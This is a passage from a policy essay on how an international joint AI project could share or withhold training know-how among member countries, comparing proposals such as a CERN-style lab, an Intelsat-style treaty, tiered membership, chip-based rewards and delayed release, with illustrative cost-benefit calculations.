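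The project could stop this by putting engineers of the same nationality in the same few compartments. But CFG suggests teams of mixed nationality and affiliation, arguing that they make it easier to move resources to the most promising research. Mixed teams would also spread know-how among the members, which a secretive project would be trying to prevent.

Even a project with strict need-to-know rules would keep some of this benefit, because someone who spends four years keeping thousands of chips working together learns a valuable trade, whatever the confidentiality agreement covers. A country without large AI companies might think that training worth paying for.

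### Independence from a single supplier

Independence is the main promise of the November 2025 memo. Abecassis and colleagues argue that countries without frontier models must choose between dependency and weakness. If they buy American or Chinese systems, the supplier's country can copy their data, restrict the service, hold back its best models, build its own values into the systems and charge unfavourable prices. If they avoid those systems, their economies and armed forces fall behind. A partnership would offer members guaranteed, cheap access to models of their own.

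Need-to-know secrecy would bring back much of this dependency inside the partnership. If the project kept its models in one host country and members used them over a network, the host could in principle read members' requests, slow the service during a dispute or keep a stronger version for itself. Members that knew little about the training would find it hard to tell whose values the model reflected. A treaty could forbid all this, and the host would have more to lose by breaking it than a foreign company has by changing its terms of service. But a formal agreement doesn't guarantee supply, as Iran found when it received no enriched uranium from Eurodif despite having a contract for it.

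The paper says the founders should choose how to handle the finished models. The options it lists include licences to members, central operation with access for members, and public release. For illustration, it assumes licences. The choice matters a great deal to the paper's argument, because central operation would give members access but much less independence than licences or public release would.

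A member that holds a model's weights can keep running the model even if a dispute suddenly cuts it off from the project, provided it has the chips. The model would gradually become outdated, and the member would need the recipe to replace it. A project worried about theft might reasonably keep the weights of its newest model at one site and let members hold those of an older one.

Members of a joint project would also compare what the project offered them with the models whose weights several companies release to the public. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that these models trail the best closed ones by only three months for some capabilities, though elsewhere in the same memo they put the gap at more than six months. Either way, a government could run a fairly recent model on its own machines without joining. The F-35's partners put up with secrecy partly because nobody else would sell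 them a comparable aircraft. A joint AI project that offered only access to a model would have much stronger competition.

The memo replies that governments can't count on free models, because some licences restrict military or commercial use and the developer's home state may stop future releases for security reasons. This objection is fair for defence and critical infrastructure, but less convincing for a ministry that wants help with paperwork, since nobody can easily take back a model it has already downloaded.

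### Checking what the project builds

Members would want to know that the model contained no hidden instructions, that staff were not training it for purposes the members had rejected, and that staff had run the safety tests honestly. At CERN, anyone who can follow the physics can check the published work. ITER's members sit on its Council, make its parts and receive an independent assessment of its management every two years.

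Governments have a particular reason to want to examine the AI models they use. As Abecassis and colleagues point out, citizens can't opt out of the tax office or the public health service the way a private firm can change its supplier. If those services depend on a model that the government can't examine, both the government and the public have to trust it anyway.

Secrecy removes only part of this benefit, because inspectors can see things their governments do not. A project might let a small panel, with at least one person from each member, examine the weights, training data and logs, then report only its conclusions. The Quebec Agreement formally gave a few British representatives a similar overview, but General Groves still controlled what Britain learned about the plants. A panel would therefore need the right to demand documents, not just a promise of cooperation.

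Inspectors also need to understand what they are looking at. A country that has never trained a large model will struggle to find someone who can spot a problem in the training logs, just as Eurodif's partners may have struggled to judge France's choice of enrichment method. If a project shares little know-how, fewer of its members will be able to check it, and those will be the ones that knew most before they joined. The project could pay for inspectors' training, but it would then be sharing much of that know-how.

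### Researchers who want to publish

Abecassis and colleagues regard researchers' unease about secretive AI companies as a strategic asset. They think many researchers would prefer to work somewhere transparent, safe and under democratic control, if it also paid well and had enough computing power. By their count, 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. A partnership of those countries might "call home" a large proportion of them.

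The number is less impressive than it looks, because it includes people who were born in, say, France or India but have spent their careers in California. It counts researchers with some tie to a possible member country, whether or not they would move. The paper also says that Meta appears to have struggled to reach the frontier despite its ample computing power, partly because it had too few leading researchers. That suggests talent is scarce, but it doesn't show that openness attracts it.

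Better evidence of interest came in January 2026, when 30 top researchers backed a planned European laboratory, according to an internal document reported in *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026). However, backing a laboratory is much easier for researchers than leaving their jobs to join it.

The leading AI companies keep their most important methods secret and still employ many of the best people, so secrecy alone doesn't drive everyone away. Secrecy would be a bigger problem for a joint project, which probably couldn't match those companies' salaries and so would be asking people to accept both less money and fewer publications. University researchers who planned to return to academic jobs would mind this most.

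A project could reduce this loss by publishing its work on safety, testing and basic theory while keeping the details of its largest training runs confidential. Scientists could publish most of the research they want to without releasing model weights. Disputes would arise over results in between, such as a new way to make models reason better, which might be a researcher's best work but also the project's most valuable secret.

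### An open laboratory in Europe

Seven European governments have chosen openness, at least in principle. On 2 December 2026 in Paris, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. The official announcement, Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), describes a non-profit laboratory "based on open science". The laboratory will do research that is too long-term for venture capital to fund alone and that needs too much computing power and engineering for universities. The founders also hope it will keep AI researchers in Europe and lead to new companies.

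The first phase has more than €1 billion. Private partners have committed €800 million over five years. They include Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns the supermarket chain Lidl, and the American chip maker AMD. The governments plan to contribute time on public supercomputers, up to 100 million GPU hours a year for five years. A GPU is the kind of chip that developers use to train AI, and a GPU hour is one chip running for an hour. The yearly maximum equals about 11,400 chips running nonstop, or a little under half of Germany's Jupiter supercomputer. Computing time is an in-kind contribution, much like ITER's magnets, but a member learns little by providing it.

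This is small for frontier AI. The private money comes to €160 million a year, and Abecassis and colleagues projected that a single leading training run would cost about $1.1 billion in 2026. The founders seem to accept that they can't win by building the largest language model, since the announcement mentions going beyond such models.

Many of the practical terms will come later. The founders plan to create a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal body that lets several EU states run a project together, and the Commission has promised to speed up its approval. The laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. When the initiative launched, the governments had not yet settled exactly what each would contribute, according to *IA*, from the Luxembourg outlet Paperjam.

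EFAI is probably the European Frontier AI Initiative, which France, Germany and the Commission announced in November 2025. CFG had hoped the project would do security-sensitive and dual-use research (work with both civilian and military applications) in-house. CFG also raised concerns about intellectual property when several contributors share a project. An open laboratory can avoid some ownership disputes, but it's poorly suited to research that its members consider dangerous to publish.

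"Open science" can mean several things, such as publishing papers but not code, or code but not weights. The more EFAI publishes, the less its knowledge will serve as an incentive to join. Members would still get benefits like those CERN offers, such as jobs, a say in the research and closer contact with the researchers. Those benefits could be substantial for a laboratory that wants to keep talent in Europe and produce start-ups, since both goals depend more on people than on documents.

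Openness fits the founders' other aim less well. Telecompaper describes the laboratory as part of an effort to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers. If EFAI publishes a much better way to train models, the companies with the most chips can apply it soonest and at the largest scale, and most of those chips are in the United States. Europe might still end up buying products based on its own breakthrough from American companies. The founders could accept that risk for early research, as CERN's members do for physics, and tighten the rules when an idea gets close to a usable model. It would be better to agree on how to make that decision before they have a valuable result.

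### Leading and following countries

Bridge powers would all be trying to catch up, so sharing suits them fairly well. Sharing would be harder to agree on with a country that was already ahead. Abecassis and colleagues expect countries that control frontier AI to have little reason to spread it, because it matters to so much of the economy as well as to security. A leading country would learn something from its partners, but it would teach them more, and some of what it taught would help their firms compete with its own.

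The simple rule for joining can show the conflict if it includes this cost. Let D be the value of the lead that a country gives up by sharing with other members. It joins if

K(m − n) + B > C + D

This example uses the same invented numbers as before for a following country, with K = 10, B = 3, C = 8 and D = 0. A leading country already has most of the know-how, so its n is higher, say 0.8. As a member it would have 0.9 of the know-how under sharing and 0.85 under secrecy. The example assumes its B is 8, because it would gain influence over its partners' AI and the use of their money and researchers. Its contribution is also 8, and under sharing it would lose a further 4 in advantage.

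| | Sharing among members | Need-to-know secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Following country | 10 against a cost of 8: joins | 5 against 8: stays out |
| Leading country | 9 against a cost of 12: stays out | 8.5 against 8: joins |

With these numbers, neither arrangement attracts both countries. The followers could pay the leader to share. Under sharing, the leader falls short by 3 and each follower has 2 to spare, so two followers could cover the difference by taking over part of the leader's contribution. But D would probably rise with every extra country that received the know-how, and voters in the follower countries might object to subsidising the richest member.

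The split could also appear within a group of bridge powers. France is home to Mistral, one of Europe's few developers of large models, and the French government might hesitate to let a joint project share Mistral's methods with competitors in Germany. The same problem would arise if the group grew. CFG suggests including Canada, Switzerland and Britain, and its *Building CERN for AI* also argues for founders outside the EU. Strong newcomers would bring know-how that the others want and would expect something in return.

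A leading country also has to consider how long its lead will last. If others are likely to catch up anyway, its know-how loses value every month, and it may get more in return for sharing now than later. Britain passed up such a chance in 1941, when it led in atomic research, and a year later it had much less to trade.

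## What else could a joint AI project offer its members?

A joint AI project that keeps its training recipe secret from its members has to give them some other reason to pay. Published proposals offer five: use of the finished models, a share of the profits, votes, advanced chips, and data centres in members' own countries. Rich countries can already buy most of these without joining a project, and the supplier can usually stop providing them. Only members get a vote in the project, but a vote gives little influence if one member can outvote all the others combined.

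| Reward | Who values it most | Can outsiders buy it? | Can someone cut it off later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of finished models | Countries with no leading developer | Usually | Yes, unless the member holds the weights |
| Share of profits | Countries that expect to earn little from AI themselves | Partly, through shares in AI companies | Yes |
| Votes | Countries that fear what the project might do | No | Yes, if the treaty allows suspension |
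| Advanced chips | Countries with the engineers and electricity to use them | Often, subject to export controls | Future deliveries only |
| Data centres at home | Countries that distrust the main host | Yes, if they can get the chips | Partly, since they still need new chips and software |

### What the rewards are worth

Cheap access to models matters most to poor countries. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) estimate that moderate use of a leading model cost about $18 a month, roughly 9 percent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia. Prices were falling fast, and the researchers accept that schemes to share access may be unnecessary if companies spread AI anyway. Canada and Germany, which could fund a good part of a joint project, can already afford the models easily.

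A rich government might pay for guaranteed access to AI models. In June 2026 the United States suspended foreign nationals' access to Mythos and Fable, the latest models from the American company Anthropic, as Rieger (2026) reported in *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI*. The EU's cybersecurity agency lost its access, while some early testers, including the American firms Cisco and Dragos, kept theirs, according to Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026). South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reports that about two weeks after the block, Washington let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms.

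No foreign government had a vote on this. A joint project could promise its members better treatment, but if it ran its models only on servers in the United States, a similar order could presumably stop those models too. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that relies on a foreign model for its public services is easy to coerce, because the supplier can threaten to withdraw it.

Money is more flexible, since a government can spend it on anything. But a government that wants income from AI can already buy shares in AI companies, and a rival proposal, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would encourage wide international shareholding in them. Shares in a joint project would offer more only if the project earned profits that no company could, which probably means a monopoly. Members would also have some reason to doubt promises of future money. France blocked Iran's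 dividends from Eurodif, and Dennis and colleagues point out that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target in 2023.

Chips are of little use to a country that lacks engineers, data and electricity. For a country that has all three, owning chips is safer than using someone else's, because a cloud provider can withdraw access at once. Still, CFG puts the average life of an AI chip at four years, so a member that loses its supply of new chips has only a few years before its machines are obsolete.

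Hosting a data centre gives a government physical control of the machines, but spreading a project's computers across separate sites makes training less efficient. In one experiment that Belfield cites, a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train this way.

### An AI project modelled on Intelsat

Governments founded Intelsat, an international organisation, to establish and own a global satellite communications system. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, argues that Intelsat is a better precedent for advanced AI than CERN or the Manhattan Project, because people will probably use AI mainly for commerce, not for science or war. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do almost any paid work more cheaply than people can.

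Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the idea into a draft treaty with nine founding members. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the chip supply chain. Taiwan is essential too, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later.

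The United States would own 52 percent of the project, and the other eight founders would together own 15 percent. The project would sell another 23 percent in stages to other governments and to companies. The last 10 percent would go to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that do not attack members or train very large models without permission. Half of that 10 percent would be divided equally among these countries and half according to population.

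Being a founder would be expensive. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Members would invest in proportion to their shares, so the eight smaller founders, with 15 percent between them, would pay an average of about $19 billion each for such a run, which might be difficult for New Zealand. Any other country would have to contribute more than 1 percent of the investment, or over $10 billion, to get a seat on the board.

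Members vote in proportion to their shares. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine).

Companies can buy shares but get no votes. If they bought the whole 23 percent, only 77 percent of the shares would carry votes. The United States would hold 52 of those 77, or 67.5 percent, enough to reach two-thirds on its own. The founders' agreement would then be the only remaining check, and the draft treaty at the end of the note leaves it out. That is probably an oversight, but an ally would want to correct it before signing.

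Countries in good standing that don't join still receive their free shares, can buy the use of some models, and get a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members also get profits in proportion to their investment, a vote, and the right to buy frontier chips. Forethought wants outsiders to do well so that they have less reason to steal the model weights or start a race. But with these benefits available to outsiders, a small country with no plans to train large models might sensibly take the free shares instead of investing.

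The draft treaty would give members protection against the United States. Half of the project's computers would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. The treaty does not list training methods among the members' benefits. The project would hire one or more companies to build the AI and would own the results.

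The founders would also hold pieces of the encrypted weights, so that no country could decrypt them alone. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the note, suggests Shamir's secret sharing, which hides the key as the point where a curve crosses the vertical axis. If six founders have to agree, the curve is a polynomial of degree five and each founder gets one point on it. Any six points determine the curve and reveal the key, while five points are consistent with every possible key.

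This protects the weights in storage, but running the model requires unlocking them, and whoever controls the servers might then be able to copy them. Forethought also concedes that the United States might refuse to give others the switches. In that case, each founder could own a fixed fraction of the chips and destroy its share if the others broke the agreement, though this would be a very costly protest. The note's author has since become less sure that an international project is desirable at all.

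Members also could not count on these terms for long. The treaty is interim, and a permanent one would replace it within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. Members would therefore renegotiate their rights just when those rights were most valuable.

### Two tiers of members and two levels of security

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) proposes a European-led project that would give full members a much better chance to learn. The project would have €30 billion to €35 billion for its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. Full members would pay substantially more than partial members and get votes and access to the most sensitive models. Partial members could use models over a network and join basic research that raised no security concerns.

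The project would sort its research in a similar way. After a three-month trial, its leaders would assign each programme to a lower or upper security level. Universities and companies across Europe could take part in most of the lower-level work. Upper-level work, such as research on cyberattacks, would almost always go to in-house teams with very little outside collaboration. Computing hubs in several countries could let more members host some of the work without exposing the sensitive part.

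This restricts people but not necessarily governments, if a full member can see what the upper-level teams have learned. CFG does not settle whether access to sensitive models includes the recipe for making them. A full member would be wise to ask, since the answer determines whether it is paying for know-how or for a service.

At first the project would release its models openly. Once open release became too dangerous, it would license the weights to qualified firms in return for funding. It would keep the most dangerous models on its own servers and charge customers to use them. If that earned more than the project spent on research, members might share the surplus.

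Membership would therefore become more valuable as the models became more dangerous. While the project gave its models away, an outsider could download the same ones as a partial member that had paid to join. Later, fewer outsiders would get the models, but members would also depend more on the project's servers.

CFG would let the project suspend a member's votes, restrict its access to sensitive technology, or expel it for a serious breach such as passing technology on without permission. So the other members could cut off almost everything a government had joined for. But a written procedure still protects members better than Turkey was protected when the United States removed it from the F-35 programme, because members know what they must not do and who decides.

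### First call on the chips

Belfield's proposal relies more heavily on chips. In his partnership, the United States, its allies and leading Western companies would commit money in advance to buy the next generation of AI chips, and use the chips to train a model in the United States. The project would then sell or transfer them to approved companies and agencies in member countries and move on to the next generation. Based on the trends in his 2024 paper, this would happen every one to two years.

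Chipmakers might eventually sell their newest chips only to the partnership, at least for a set period. That would solve the main problem with chips as a reward, which is that outsiders can buy the same ones. Members would mostly get them second-hand, though. If a chip lasts four years on average and the project keeps it for one or two, a member would receive it with two or three years left.

Members could use the finished model over a network, or, if security were good enough, the project could send the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each member country, which would adapt the model and offer it to local users. Belfield compares this second arrangement to a central enrichment plant that ships uranium to power stations under international inspection. However, inspectors can find missing uranium by weighing what is left, and a similar check would not reveal that someone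 had copied the model, because copying leaves the original file in place.

Allies would probably have no formal votes. Belfield expects the United States to consult them and then decide, because it would not accept being outvoted. Allies could complain and, in the end, leave. He thinks they have some leverage because they could start their own project with Dutch and East Asian chipmaking, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. But he calls this very much a second-best option, partly because the East Asian allies depend on the United States for their defence.

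A hardware veto might give the allies a firmer guarantee. Belfield also describes chips that would start a large training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically. In theory, a change of policy in Washington could not override this veto. But any ally could use it to hold up the whole project, which is presumably why the United States would resist it.

This plan probably has the best chance of attracting the leading country, because that country would give up so little. Its appeal to allies depends on whether they trust that consultation will influence decisions, and the sudden block on Anthropic's models makes that harder to believe than it was when Belfield wrote.

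### Benefits for countries that can't pay much

Dennis and colleagues don't limit their discussion to formal members, and they focus mostly on low- and middle-income countries. They describe three things rich countries and AI companies could share: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and the money earned from AI.

A joint AI project could also offer its members resources such as computing power, data, trained people and information about how to train models. Governments could set up a shared pool of computers, pay for cloud computing or fund technical training. Training is the hardest of these to take back, so governments running a secretive project would want to limit it.

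Subsidies, lower prices in poorer countries or openly released models could provide access to AI. Money could come from larger aid budgets or from a global fund that owned shares in AI companies and paid out the dividends. AI companies could also sign a "windfall clause", a promise to give away part of any profits above a very high level.

A joint project could use several of these to attract countries that could never afford a $10 billion board seat. They would suit Kenya better than France, whose government is more likely to want the means to build its own AI. Sharing those means is risky, however. Dennis and colleagues cite models in which technology transfers narrow the gap between countries, and one that had been too far behind to compete then joins the race.

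### Between full sharing and full secrecy

A project could take a middle course between showing members everything and showing them almost nothing by publishing its safety research and restricting the rest. This would help it recruit staff but, as at CERN, would give governments little extra reason to join.

Safety research is also hard to separate from other AI work. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that cooperation on it can advance AI capabilities, expose sensitive information and give partners opportunities to do harm. For instance, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. A full account of how testers got a model to help design a pathogen would help anyone who wanted to do the same. A sensible project would publish its general findings and share the dangerous details only with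 its members' safety institutes. Access to those details would then be a modest incentive to join.

The project could restore more of what members lose to secrecy by releasing new methods to all of them after a delay of, say, a year. Until then, only the people who needed the methods would have access. Members' engineers would eventually learn all the methods, and a leading country could keep its advantage a little longer, which might persuade it to join.

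The illustrative rule for joining suggests how long the delay could be. A following country's benefits came to 5 under need-to-know secrecy and 10 under sharing, against a cost of 8. If know-how keeps a fraction d of its value until the project hands it over, the benefits are roughly

5 + 5d

The country joins if d is more than 0.6. If know-how loses half its value every year, d falls to 0.6 after just under nine months, so the country would not join if the delay were one year.

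AI know-how may lose value faster than that. According to estimates in the Abecassis memo, openly released models trail the best closed ones by only months. A year-old recipe might therefore produce a model no better than one anyone can download, although engineers could still learn from it. It might also remain dangerous, because a method that helps with weapons can still do so after companies find a better one. The treaty would need to fix the release date in advance and let the project postpone it only by a vote and for stated reasons, because the members with the lead would otherwise always find a reason to wait.

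The project could also license confidential material for specific uses, as ITER does with suppliers' trade secrets. For example, it could give a member a model's weights and part of the training recipe to run public services or check the model for hidden behaviour, but forbid the member from using them to train a rival model.

A licence would restore much of a member's independence and let its own experts examine the model. The drawback is that every country that takes a licence would hold another copy of the weights. The limits on use would also be hard to enforce, because an engineer who has studied a recipe to inspect a model will still know it when she changes jobs. ITER's remedy for misuse is damages, which would be too weak for AI because money would not bring stolen weights back. Licences would be safer for parts of the recipe that are useless without the rest.

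### Does secrecy pay for itself?

Suppose a project has ten members, and under need-to-know secrecy each needs a further reward worth 3 to join, which is the shortfall in the illustrative rule. The rewards cost 30 in total. Suppose also that a leak would cost 200 and that its probability is 30 percent without secrecy. Secrecy pays if

(probability of a leak without secrecy − probability with it) × cost of a leak > cost of the rewards

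| Probability of a leak with secrecy | Expected loss avoided | Cost of rewards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 30 | Gain of 10 |
| 20% | 20 | 30 | Loss of 10 |

To break even, secrecy has to cut the probability by 15 percentage points, since 30 is 15 percent of 200.

A reward can cost the project less than it is worth to the member. For example, the project has to build its data centres somewhere, so putting one in Canada might please Canada at little extra cost. If all the rewards cost half as much, for a total of 15, secrecy would be worthwhile even if it cut the probability only to 20 percent.

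Secrecy has other drawbacks, however. Belfield says that protection against hostile states can involve windowless rooms, a ban on personal devices, intrusive vetting and having to get permission to travel to conferences. He expects such rules to slow research and make it much harder to recruit and keep staff. If the project lost 10 as a result, that would cancel the whole gain in the better case.

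The members' incentive to prevent a leak also depends on who it would harm. If half of the 200 fell on countries outside the project, even the larger cut in probability would save the members only 20, so they would have no reason to spend 30 on rewards. Secrecy would still be worth it for the world as a whole. Urenco's founders were in a similar position when Khan took their centrifuge designs.

A short delay could do better than full secrecy. If the delay kept all ten members without further rewards and cut the probability of a leak to 20 percent, its net benefit would be 20. The net benefit of full secrecy is only 10, even when it cuts the probability to 10 percent.

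Most of these numbers are unknown. The probability of a leak is especially hard to estimate because few comparable thefts are public and skilled spies leave no sign of them. Belfield reports that in 2024 no AI company met the third of five security levels devised by the research organisation RAND, the level meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders. This suggests the risk was high, but it isn't enough to calculate a probability. The harm from a leak depends on what the model can do, who gets it, and whether others would soon have built something similar.

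The reward each member needs is the easiest number to find out, because governments will state it when they negotiate, though they have a strong incentive to exaggerate. Once the founders have that number and a rough range for the damage, they can work out how much secrecy would have to reduce the probability of that damage. They can then ask security experts whether a particular rule, such as keeping the recipe from member governments, could plausibly achieve a reduction that large.
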